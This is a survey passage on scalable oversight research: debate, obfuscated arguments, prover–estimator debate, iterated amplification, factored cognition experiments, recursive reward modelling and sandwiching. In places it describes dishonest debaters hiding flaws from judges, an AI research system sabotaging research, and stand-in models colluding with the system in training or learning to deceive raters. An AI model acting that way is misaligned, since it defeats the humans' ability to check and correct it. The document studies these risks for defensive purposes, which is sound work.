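A judge who sees only the last step of a debate will also miss some tricks. For example, A might use "capacity" to mean the load at which a pier cracks in one part of its argument and the load at which it collapses in another. *Writeup* (2020), by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, introduced a remedy called cross-examination. The system running the debate keeps a copy of a debater from the moment it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no access to the rest of the argument, so it cannot choose a meaning to fit what came later.

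Debate assumes that the judge will find lies harder to defend than to refute, which Irving and colleagues call the central claim of their proposal. Besides the digit experiment, they had some informal evidence from a game in which two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal one pixel to the judge, and players who knew the game found it extremely difficult to lie. But a player in that game can support a claim with a pixel, which the opponent cannot fake. Many arguments never come down to a fact that definite, especially if they combine several pieces of weak evidence.

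Whether human judges can assess a narrow claim and see through lies is an empirical question that no theorem can settle, so Irving and Askell called on psychologists and other social scientists to join the research. They expected debate to amplify the judge's strengths and weaknesses. A good judge could follow reasoning they would never have come up with, but a judge who welcomes flattering evidence would train debaters to supply it. They guessed, from intuition alone, that debate works only if the judge's ability is above some threshold. To test this, they proposed experiments in which people play both the debaters and the judge, so that researchers would not have to wait for better AI. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, later found that human judges with limited access to a text could use debates about it to reach the truth.

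### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported a problem that remains even when the judge does everything right. They ran debates about physics questions with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error somewhere in it, without either side knowing where. They call this an obfuscated argument.

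The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Quick tests can prove that such a number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater, A, claims that it has none, and argues that there is no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but if the opponent, B, could reliably tell which, B could factor the number, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. B therefore knows that A is wrong but cannot show where, whereas in the debate about counting primes B could always point to the wrong half because the theory gave B unlimited computing power.

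Barnes and Christiano doubted that this argument would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard and testing is easy. They were more concerned that a similar method worked on ordinary questions. The dishonest debater picks a claim that would be true if the false answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then adds more claims of the same kind. Out of ten claims, about five will be false, and the debater can build on the false ones without knowing which they are. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

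To the judge, an obfuscated argument looks much like a long honest one. In both cases, one debater trusts the argument and the other believes there is an error somewhere in it. Any single step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one, so the verdict may depend on very small differences in confidence. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest arguments, and each already had about 30 steps. If 30 independent steps are each 99 per cent certain, there is a 74 per cent chance that all of them hold. At 96 per cent each, the chance is 29 per cent. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99 per cent sure of a step to side with the honest debater, and thought this was probably too much to ask.

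They concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors, or robust enough that a few errors would not overturn it. This standard excludes a lot of what experts know. An expert may be right to be 90 per cent sure of something because they have seen many similar cases, but have no step-by-step proof that a layperson could check.

The error on page 140 is not obfuscated, because B knows where it is. But suppose the report relies on a wind simulation with thousands of settings, and B can tell from similar bridges that the result is implausibly good. B can say that one of the settings must be wrong, but not which one, so the judge has no specific setting to check.

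### Prover–estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, gives an answer and breaks it into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The prover then picks a claim and bets that the estimate for it is too high or too low. It breaks that claim into smaller ones, and the process repeats until a human judges one small claim directly.

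The prover wins or loses the difference between the estimate and the result. Suppose that the prover's answer rests on ten claims, one of which is false, but neither system can identify which one. The estimator gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so the answer as a whole fails. If this is the last round, the prover picks a claim and bets that 90 per cent is too low, and the human checks the claim. The prover gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average it gains nothing by hiding the flaw. An honest prover that has established that all ten claims are true gains 0.1 every time, and more if the estimator gives the claims a lower chance of being true.

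Earlier rounds have no human verdict, so the protocol compares the estimator's new figures with its previous ones. If the figures change in the direction the prover predicted, the estimator loses points. Rewards grow each round so an honest prover can make up for early losses when the estimator is finally penalized.

An estimator can still defeat a good argument by casting slight doubt on many claims at once, so the guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be *stable*. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is fairly small. The paper gives the example of a drug that works according to two thirds of the studies on it. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A 5 per cent doubt about each study then produces at most a 20 per cent doubt about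 whether the drug works.

The claim that a bridge is safe is much less stable, because it holds only if every part can bear its load. With 400 parts, a doubt of 0.25 per cent about each could add up to complete doubt about the bridge, so ρ is 400. The estimator can still win against a prover who calls an unsafe bridge safe, but an honest prover may earn almost nothing for showing that a safe bridge is safe. The claim that a bridge is unsafe is easier to defend, since it needs only one overloaded part. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this imbalance and argue that people should distrust conclusions that depend very precisely on many uncertain judgements.

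It is uncertain how far the result carries over to real training. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but the procedure for building it uses correct answers that nobody has. The bound on the estimator's size also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims in a round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers average results over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The theorem has already needed correction, and the July 2026 version fixes an error in how an earlier one defined stability.

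### Counting the judge's time

Debate is meant to save human effort, and theorists have tried to work out how much. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) has debater A write out its reasoning in full and debater B point to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step. The number of human judgements therefore stays the same however long the reasoning is, and a rater could supervise the drafting of a legal contract of any length by reading a small, fixed number of sentences. The honest debater also needs little more computing power than doing the task would take, which is why the method is called doubly efficient. The method requires A to spell out everything in steps that a person could check, including the parts that nobody disputes.

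This theory represents the human as an *oracle*, a box that answers any question it receives. In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. A more realistic version lets people disagree. Suppose A is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out for a clear flaw. A must state what share of people would agree, say three quarters. If B objects, human raters answer the question, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

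The number of judgements is constant here too, but it can be enormous. Even in a favourable case, where a small change in the raters' answers changes the final result by at most the same amount, the protocol as printed would need about 20 million answers to the disputed question. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants. Nobody would run the protocol with this many judgements, and the result is useful mainly because it shows that this number does not grow with the task.

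The answers of an oracle of this kind define what is correct, so it can be inconsistent but not wrong. If every rater skips the tables, their verdict on the bridge is still correct under this theory. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is fallible and leave open what happens when the oracle gives wrong answers to some questions. Their 2025 protocol does not settle this, because it also uses the human's answer in the last round as the truth.

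*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's effort by the number of bits, or yes-or-no facts, the judge reads. Debater A records the result of every elementary step in a computation, and debater B gives the number of a step that is wrong. The judge reads that number, then the step's result and its two inputs, each one bit. Numbering a million steps takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in all. The paper proves that for every problem debate can efficiently decide, the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. If the answer depends on every part of the input, the judge cannot read far fewer bits, because 20 yes-or-no readings can lead to only about a million different places.

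The judge in this model reads every bit correctly and applies a fixed rule, and the debaters again have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list human value judgements and debaters with limited computing power among the open problems. The number of bits read is also a poor measure of a person's work, because an engineer who opens page 140 has to understand the headings and units before making the one comparison that matters. When the judge reads so few bits, misreading even one can reverse the verdict.

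Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, allow for some wrong answers from the human. They object that debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which has to be truthful. They instead use a single system, which has to prove its result to a verifier who spot-checks the human judgements on which the result depends. This works if changing a small share of those judgements would not change the result. If the result can withstand errors in 1 per cent of them, the most efficient version needs on the order of 100 checks, whether the system relied on ten thousand judgements or ten million. Chen and colleagues think this condition is natural, because a result that a few human mistakes could overturn is not very meaningful anyway. The verdict on the bridge fails the condition, since it can depend on a single pier.

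### What a safety case would require

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by producing false results.

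One of the main assumptions is that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough on the questions that judges will face. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to cancel out over training, but systematic errors have to stay within a limit. Systematic errors can arise if people's verdicts differ from the truth, or if the model that stands in for the human in most debates differs from the people it imitates. That model might even misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

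Trial debates could provide some of the evidence. In mathematics, researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers. For the bridge, engineers could plant faults in sound reports and count how often judges side with the debater that exposes them. Buhl and colleagues warn that good results on questions with known answers may not carry over to questions without them, where researchers can look only for biases they already know about. It is also unclear how much systematic error would be acceptable.

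They limit their example to technical questions about AI research, where they expect people to be less biased than on value judgements. They still expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. They suggest giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, and letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. They did not consider the overall argument strong with the techniques available in 2025.

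## The human as part of the reasoning process in amplification

A debate judge rules on the points the debaters raise, but in amplification the person chooses the subquestions and combines the assistants' answers. A model then learns to give the combined answer without help, and the improved model becomes the assistant for harder questions.

### The training loop

In their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues call the method iterated amplification. A person, H, works with several copies of a model, X, as a team that should answer questions better than X can alone. X then trains on the team's answers, a step known as distillation, and the cycle repeats with the better X.

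```
start with an untrained model X
repeat:
    for each question Q in a batch:
        repeat k times:
            H asks a subquestion
            a copy of X answers it
        H works out an answer A to Q from the replies
        save the pair (Q, A)
    train X to give A when asked Q
```

At first the model X gives useless replies, so the human H answers only questions simple enough to answer without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into simple ones for X to answer, and X learns to answer the harder questions too. As training continues, H and X together can still answer slightly harder questions than X can alone, and X keeps learning from their answers.

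The amount of thinking behind each answer grows quickly with each round. Suppose X can already do what H does alone, H always asks five subquestions, and training copies the team perfectly. After one round, an answer from X is equivalent to the work of six people. After two rounds it is equivalent to the work of 31 people, and after ten rounds, about 12 million. Nobody has to assemble such a team, because each round needs only one layer of subquestions.

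Most of the time, a model stands in for H. Christiano and colleagues expect this model to need much less data than X would need to learn the whole task, because it learns only how to split questions and combine replies. It has to keep learning throughout training, since H will respond differently as X's replies improve. Once trained, X answers questions without splitting them.

### Two rounds on the bridge report

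Suppose X can already look up a figure in a report. In the first round, H gets questions about single parts of the bridge, such as whether pier 4 can carry its load. H asks three copies of X for the largest load on the pier, the pier's capacity, and whether the listed loads include a safety margin. One copy finds a load of 9,000 kilonewtons in the table on page 140, and another finds a capacity of 8,000. The third finds a note on page 12 that readers must add the margin themselves. H answers that the pier is overloaded. X trains on this answer and thousands like it from other reports, until it can answer directly whether a given part can carry its load.

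In the second round, H gets the original question, whether the report supports the design. H asks which parts carry load, whether each is strong enough, and whether the ground and wind studies fit the site. X can now answer a question about one pier without help, so a single copy replies that pier 4 is overloaded. Without opening page 140, H concludes that the report does not support the design. X trains on this answer and on others about whole reports. In a later round, H could ask which of two bridges a city should build and treat the safety of each as one subquestion.

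### What the person has to be able to do

Amplification assumes that the human, H, is competent at small steps, such as seeing that 9,000 is more than 8,000. H must also find a useful way to split each question, combine the answers without seeing all the work that produced them, and mean well throughout.

Splitting can go wrong even on short questions. For *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), a set of test questions for AI systems, workers wrote out the steps needed to answer each question. The title question can be split by asking when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented. Asking which items he used and whether a laptop was among them is a natural split too, but it works less well because no source lists everything he used. Some workers wrote steps that nobody could answer, so the researchers gave them the facts the question writer had in mind and made them name a Wikipedia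 page for each step. The workers also knew the right answer, whereas H in amplification has neither the facts nor the answer in advance.

However, H does not have to split questions well. According to Christiano and colleagues, if ten copies working together do even 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. H can waste a lot of effort on pointless subquestions as long as some of them help.

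Combining the replies often takes value judgements as well as arithmetic. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X can estimate building costs, forecast delays and work out which groups of passengers each design would serve badly. H then has to decide how much inconvenience to one group is worth a given saving, probably without having read any of the studies. Christiano and colleagues want X to learn these judgements along with the facts.

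H's intentions matter because the method has no outside measure of a good answer, so X learns whatever aims guide H's choices. In the comments on *Solving math problems by relay*, Goldhaber and Evans's account of an experiment with programmers, readers disagreed about how good those aims must be. Some thought H must already have good values because the method amplifies whatever values H has. One thought honesty was enough, meaning that each copy works on its own question and passes on messages that people can read, as in a bureaucracy where everyone just does their job. Another doubted that most people would be safe with that much power, even by their own standards. It is probably easier to check that a hired contractor is honest than that they have good values, but a system that is only honest would help with a harmful request as readily as with a good one.

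### A person consulting copies of themselves

If the loop ran forever and every copy were perfect, X would approach an ideal called HCH, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2016. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018), a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name is also recursive, since HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

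Christiano considered HCH his best precise definition of a person's enlightened judgement, though he thought it had plenty of problems. HCH resembles Shah and colleagues' idealised supervisor, who can reflect without limit, except that in HCH the reflection comes from a huge number of people who each think briefly.

One reader objected that more than one machine might fit the definition, and some of them might be strange. For example, if Hugh always passed hard questions to the machine and repeated its reply, any reply would fit the definition. Limiting the number of layers removes this ambiguity, because the copies at the bottom have to answer unaided.

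If Hugh refuses to rely on arguments he cannot follow, the system is more likely to serve his interests but less able to solve hard problems. Christiano left open whether a prudent person could have a system that does both.

### Can small steps reach any answer?

The nonprofit Ought studied this question under the name *factored cognition*. Ought (2018) defined it as splitting the thinking behind an answer into "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people can supervise without knowing the overall problem.

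Small steps are enough to carry out any known procedure that a computer can run. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, showed this by building a question-answering program that saved a person's replies and reused them. After he worked through two short expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can describe any computation, the program could evaluate every other expression without him. But an expression in a programming language already specifies what to do, unlike a question about the safety of a bridge, so Elkins's result leaves open whether people can also find the right procedure in small steps.

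Critics doubt that every important problem can be split into parts, though they accept that many can, since factories and markets do this routinely. A single part that can't be split may be enough to spoil the final answer. Defenders reply that a person who thinks alone for years also works on one small problem at a time. But that person remembers what they have learned, while a copy of X starts each subquestion with only what H has written down.

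Christiano and colleagues point to human organisations, which often achieve more than any one member could. They argue that copies of X should be easier to coordinate than employees because they have no rival interests or office politics, and they can work one after another if a task cannot be done in parallel. Critics answer that much of the trouble in organisations comes from moving information between people who each know only part of what is needed, and that this problem remains even when everyone wants the same thing.

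A large tree of copies may also favour persuasive messages over true ones. A copy near the bottom might ignore its subquestion and report that the person at the top urgently needs to hear something else. If the message is persuasive enough, each layer passes it on, even though every copy means well. With millions of copies, the messages that reach the top could be very persuasive. Defenders suggest using most of the copies to check the others, but designing those checks might be as hard as the original problem.

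Some knowledge is hard to put into subquestions. An engineer with thirty years' experience may glance at a drawing and feel that a pier is too slender, without being able to say why. If H is that engineer, H can use the feeling in a single step without explaining it. If H lacks the experience, no list of subquestions will supply it. Christiano and colleagues concede that splitting a problem can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They reply that the finished model, X, does not have to split anything and may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which would make it faster than the team. But X trains by imitating the team's answers, so if an intuition led it to a better answer, that answer would count as a mistake.

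Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made a more general complaint in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. He wrote that Christiano's replies tended to answer one objection while making other difficulties worse, and that he could see no single version of the scheme in which everything worked at once. The size of the steps may be an example, since smaller steps are easier for the person to do and to check but lose more context.

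### An algorithm in place of the person

No person took part in the 2018 experiments, so they could not settle these disputes. Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on five kinds of puzzle with definite answers. In one, a fixed rule shuffles 64 items, and X has to say where an item will be after a given number of shuffles. To find its place after 20 shuffles, H asks where it will be after 10, and then where an item starting from there will be after 10 more. In another, X has to find the length of the shortest route between two points in a network.

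X learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, though each question took about twice as much computation. The amplification loop needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to H for each task, while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. This supports the idea that splitting questions is easier to learn than answering them.

But H was a program the researchers had written for each puzzle. It always had a valid way to split the question. When it asked for a basic fact, such as where one shuffle moves an item, it got the correct answer directly instead of relying on X. When the replies contradicted each other, it answered with a question mark. The experiments show that training can work when H does its job perfectly. They don't test whether a person can find useful splits, notice contradictions, or combine facts with values. Christiano and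 colleagues say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split interesting real problems. In OpenAI's announcement of the work, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from real people.

### Tests with people

Ought had begun to test people without any AI. In late 2018 it ran seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI, MIRI and similar organisations. Most sessions used reading comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work and could pass subquestions to one another. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few.

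Ought thought the time limit had made people frantic, and came to prefer limits on how much text each person could read and write. It tentatively concluded that factored cognition was "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the same participants could learn to solve these questions reliably with more practice and more time.

The relay experiment that Goldhaber and Evans describe took place at Ought in the same period. Each programmer worked on a mathematical puzzle for ten minutes, then handed their notes and code to someone who had not seen the earlier work. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. In total, 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One player recalled inheriting ten pages of notes that took the whole turn to read. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained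 task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one puzzle, a mistake in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 players.

These results provide little evidence about splitting a problem in general, because every player could see the whole puzzle, the players worked in sequence instead of in a tree, and some could not have solved the puzzles alone. Most players were also new to the game. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that the relay is probably less efficient than ordinary work when the players are inexperienced.

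In 2019 Ought switched from having people build answers in pieces to having them check answers in pieces. *What we do and why* (Ought, 2019) explains that splitting any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subtasks, and that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide which of two experts was telling the truth about a music review. The judge could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions, and a different judge settled each question by the same procedure.

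These trees also grew too large. One ran for more than two months, with 22 people completing 195 assignments, and never produced an answer. Ought then had the two experts agree on a single branch to follow, which made the exercise much more like a debate. Ought had also hoped that participants would discover good ways to question the experts, but they mostly found tricks that suited this particular game. It decided that a few people with some background in probability and logic would have to work on the problem full time. If Ought is right, finding a useful split is a job for specialists, and ordinary raters may not be able to do it.

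*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants checked single steps of an argument. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against it. Each participant saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

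On 49 arguments of the deepest kind, this method classified 69 per cent of the claims correctly, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. Ten of the 11 claims it accepted were true, but it rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. Ought chose the rule for combining people's estimates after seeing the results, and other rules gave accuracies as low as 55 per cent, so the improvement over guessing is fragile.

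Some mistakes came from lost context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included the phrases "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties. The clues to their age, such as one of them having finished college, were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. Ought hoped that larger trees would leave room for such details.

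Ought published no further experiments of this kind. Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, pointed this out in a comment on Evans's summary of the study and added that the results had seemed inconclusive. Ought later built Elicit, an AI research assistant that reviews scientific literature in steps people can inspect.

In more recent work, language models often do the splitting. An early test by the research group EleutherAI used arithmetic problems with nested brackets. With one level of nesting, GPT-3 was right 66 per cent of the time when it worked in steps and 15 per cent when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17 and 2 per cent, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), a model answers each subquestion without seeing the original question, so its wording cannot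 bias the answer.

Two projects automate all of H's work. The system in *Human Cognition Inspired RAG with Knowledge Graph for Complex Problem Solving* (2025) chooses how many subquestions to use. To find out when the manager who recruited David Beckham was in charge of Manchester United, it can first identify the manager as Alex Ferguson. *Explicit v.s. Implicit Memory* (2025) gives a model separate written instructions for dividing a question, solving the parts and merging the results. A model can handle thousands of pieces cheaply, so large trees are much less of an obstacle than they were for Ought. But these questions have definite answers that researchers can check, so the tests show whether a model can split a question usefully and cannot show whether it would make the value judgements that amplification takes from the person.

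### Summarising books in pieces

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) ran the largest of these tests to train a model on human judgements. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels, which averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into passages and the model summarised every passage. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left.

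People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, as in ordinary RLHF. They judged each summary only against the text it summarized, which might itself be a set of summaries. They did not have to read the whole book, which would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement. But the program decided how to split the book, so the experiment did not test whether people can find a useful split.

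To test the result, Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the model's summaries. Just over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 and more than 15 per cent scored 5, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. The model's average was still well below the human average. Many of its summaries read like lists of events, and its summaries of whole books scored lower than its summaries of separate pieces.

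The model also lost context, as Ought's participants had. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had proposed marriage. Dividing the book better might prevent this mistake. Wu and colleagues were less hopeful about themes that build gradually, such as a growing resentment, because each sign may be too minor to include in a chapter summary.

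The bridge report could have the same problem. The final summary would mention the overloaded pier if whoever summarised page 140 knew that it mattered. But if twenty chapters each made a slightly optimistic assumption, none of these would be worth mentioning in its chapter's summary, and the person who combines the summaries would never learn of them. The tree of summaries does help with errors that someone suspects, since a reader who doubts a statement in the final summary can often trace it back to the original passage.

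### Recursive reward modelling

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed a hybrid method in which the human is again a rater. A person first trains a simple assistant by rating its work unaided. That assistant helps the person rate a more capable model, which can then help the person rate the next model. Leike and colleagues describe this as a form of iterated amplification in which the model learns from ratings instead of imitating answers that the person and assistant produce together.

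Their main example is a model that writes fantasy novels. Reading and rating every draft would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, follow how the characters develop and check the grammar. Each of these jobs is easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistants with ordinary ratings. For the bridge, an assistant could list the load and capacity of every part with page numbers, and the person could then rate the longer answer in minutes.

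The change from imitation to rating matters for the engineer's intuition about the slender pier. In amplification by imitation, a model is penalised for departing from the team's answer, even if its own answer is better. With rating, it can earn a high rating for an answer the team would never have thought of, provided the person and the assistants recognise that it is good.

The proposal depends on outputs being easier to evaluate than to produce. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for yes-or-no questions, such as the bridge question, where checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. As in prover–estimator debate, an explanation helps less when the answer is that the bridge is safe, because it has to cover every part of the bridge.

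The person also does some of H's work, because they have to decide which aspects of the result the assistants should examine. The list of aspects has to be complete, because if no assistant checks whether a novel is original, for example, training may reward a plot copied from another book. Leike and colleagues propose that one assistant draw up the list and another look for omissions.

With each generation, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and relies more on the assistants. Leike and colleagues compare the person to someone who works at every level of a company, teaching employees their jobs, showing managers how to evaluate them, and instructing the chief executive. They do not settle whether the mistakes of one generation grow in the next. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that people may need tools for looking inside the models as well as good ratings,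 in case an assistant or the reward model has learned to deceive them.

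## How much the human needs to know

All three methods are designed for a human who knows less than the system, but how much less varies between them. Suppose someone with no engineering training gives feedback on the bridge report. As a rater in RLHF, they would have to find the overloaded pier unaided. As a debate judge, they would only have to follow an argument about pages that the debaters had already found. In amplification, they would have to think to ask about each part that carries a load.

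The choice between the methods therefore depends partly on how much less a person can know than a system and still tell its good answers from its bad ones. If people can do this by looking at the finished answer, debate and amplification add work for little benefit. If they can't, companies will need better-informed raters or a method that requires less of them.

### Checking and producing

All three methods assume that checking an answer takes less knowledge or effort than producing it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption fundamental to any plan for supervising strong models with weaker ones. *The Future of Facts* (2026) traces one version of it to computer science, where solving a puzzle can take far more work than checking the solution. Another version concerns taste: people can recognise the brilliance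 of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it. The case for relying on human raters in RLHF rests mostly on this second version.

There is some direct evidence for the assumption from mathematics. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), three language models wrote solutions to very hard problems, human annotators marked every step as right or wrong, and each model then checked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the models judged steps correctly more often than they had written correct steps. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, so the models must have caught some of their own errors.

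The assumption that checking an answer is easier than producing one can fail when a question has many right answers. The person answering can pick an easy one, but the checker has to judge whatever is submitted. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives the example of naming two networks with different structures. Anyone can draw one with three links and another with four, but if someone submits two huge networks with the same number of links, it can be very hard to tell whether their structures differ. Similarly, an engineer can design a safe bridge by choosing a familiar type and making every part thicker than necessary, but checking a stranger's unusual design may take more skill.

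A program can also correctly judge some things that people misjudge, such as the strongest moves in Go. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, notes that this was not a problem in training the Go program AlphaGo Zero, because the rules of the game determine who won. There is no comparable rule for determining whether health advice is good.

Checking must be hard to exploit as well as easy to do. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good checker: its verdicts track the truth, checking takes far less work than producing an answer, and a system trained to win its approval cannot do so with false claims. The paper argues that only formal checkers, such as programs that verify proofs or run code, currently meet all three, and that human raters fail the third under enough training pressure. Imprecision alone also makes a checker less useful.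 In the paper's simulation, a checker whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and the improvement was about half what a perfect checker would have achieved.

Even with a perfect formal checker, a person has to know whether the right thing was checked. A proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirms that a formal statement follows from the axioms, but *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) points out that someone still has to know whether the statement is the one the author meant. The paper cites a 2026 project that translated 26 textbooks into the proof language Lean and relied mainly on AI systems to compare the translations with the originals. Many of the translated statements were wrong. Similarly, a program could confirm that every load in the bridge report is below the listed capacity,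 but a person would have to know that the loads need a safety margin.

### Sandwiching

To test how much a supervisor needs to know, researchers need the right answers, and the supervisors must not have them. Cotra proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group supervises the model, using whatever help a method provides, and the experts then check the result. For example, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. People who speak only English would do the same for a French translation model, with only a dictionary to help them. The help could come from debate, splitting problems into parts or better training for raters, so researchers could in principle use sandwiching to compare all three views of the human.

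Bowman and colleagues tested the idea in 2022 with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and published answer keys replaced the experts. One group answered questions from MMLU, a collection of practice exams in school, university and professional subjects. The other answered questions from QuALITY, a dataset about short stories of around 5,000 words, and had five minutes per question, which is too little time to read a story. Every question had four answer options.

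On the exam questions, participants were right 57 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the model, whose best score alone was 66 per cent. On the stories, they scored 49 per cent alone and 77 per cent with the model, whose best score alone was 67 per cent. Combining four participants' votes, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy to 78 per cent on the exams and 86 per cent on the stories. Published estimates for experts were 90 and 94 per cent respectively.

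These figures come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues hired ten but excluded one from each group who beat the model without help and so was not a novice in the sense the experiment requires. The researchers also showed participants the right answer after each question, so they could learn which tactics worked. Someone supervising a system on questions nobody can answer has no such feedback.

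Some of the tactics were a small-scale, improvised version of amplification. Participants asked the model for separate facts and definitions before asking the whole question. They also turned each option into a true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between, so that the model's earlier replies would not affect later ones. They learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. For the stories, they asked it for quotations and then searched the text for them. These checks caught many errors, but even when the combined vote was as confident as the scale allowed, it was wrong on 19 per cent of exam questions and 12 per cent of story questions.

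*Confirmation bias* casts doubt on how much participants checked the model's answers in the exam task. A reanalysis found that they were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the model. They may have done well by answering the questions they already knew and taking the model's word on the rest. This strategy can do better than either the person or the model alone if they know different things, but it involves no checking, and it stops working once the model knows everything the person does. People probably also talk longer about questions they find hard, which could also explain the pattern.

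The same paper describes a new experiment designed to remove this advantage. Its 192 participants answered questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person got four questions with two options, and the model's direct answer was right for exactly three of them. Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before they talked to the model and 71 per cent afterwards, less than the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting its direct answer. But in 72 conversations, a participant reached the right answer although the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, had pieced the answer together from several replies, or both.

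### Consultancy

Many debate experiments compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a judge questions a single adviser. The researchers tell the adviser which of two answers to defend. The assigned answer is correct half the time, and the judge does not know when.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst-case version of RLHF. In both, a person without the relevant knowledge deals with one system that may mislead them. In ordinary RLHF, a system may gradually learn to mislead, for instance by agreeing with whatever its raters seem to believe, whereas a consultant with the wrong answer is instructed to mislead. The even split between right and wrong answers also makes consultancy harsher than RLHF usually is, because a real model may be right much more than half the time.

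Consultancy resembles everyday use of chatbots as well, and Zhang and colleagues compare the user they study to a consultancy judge.

### Debates about short stories

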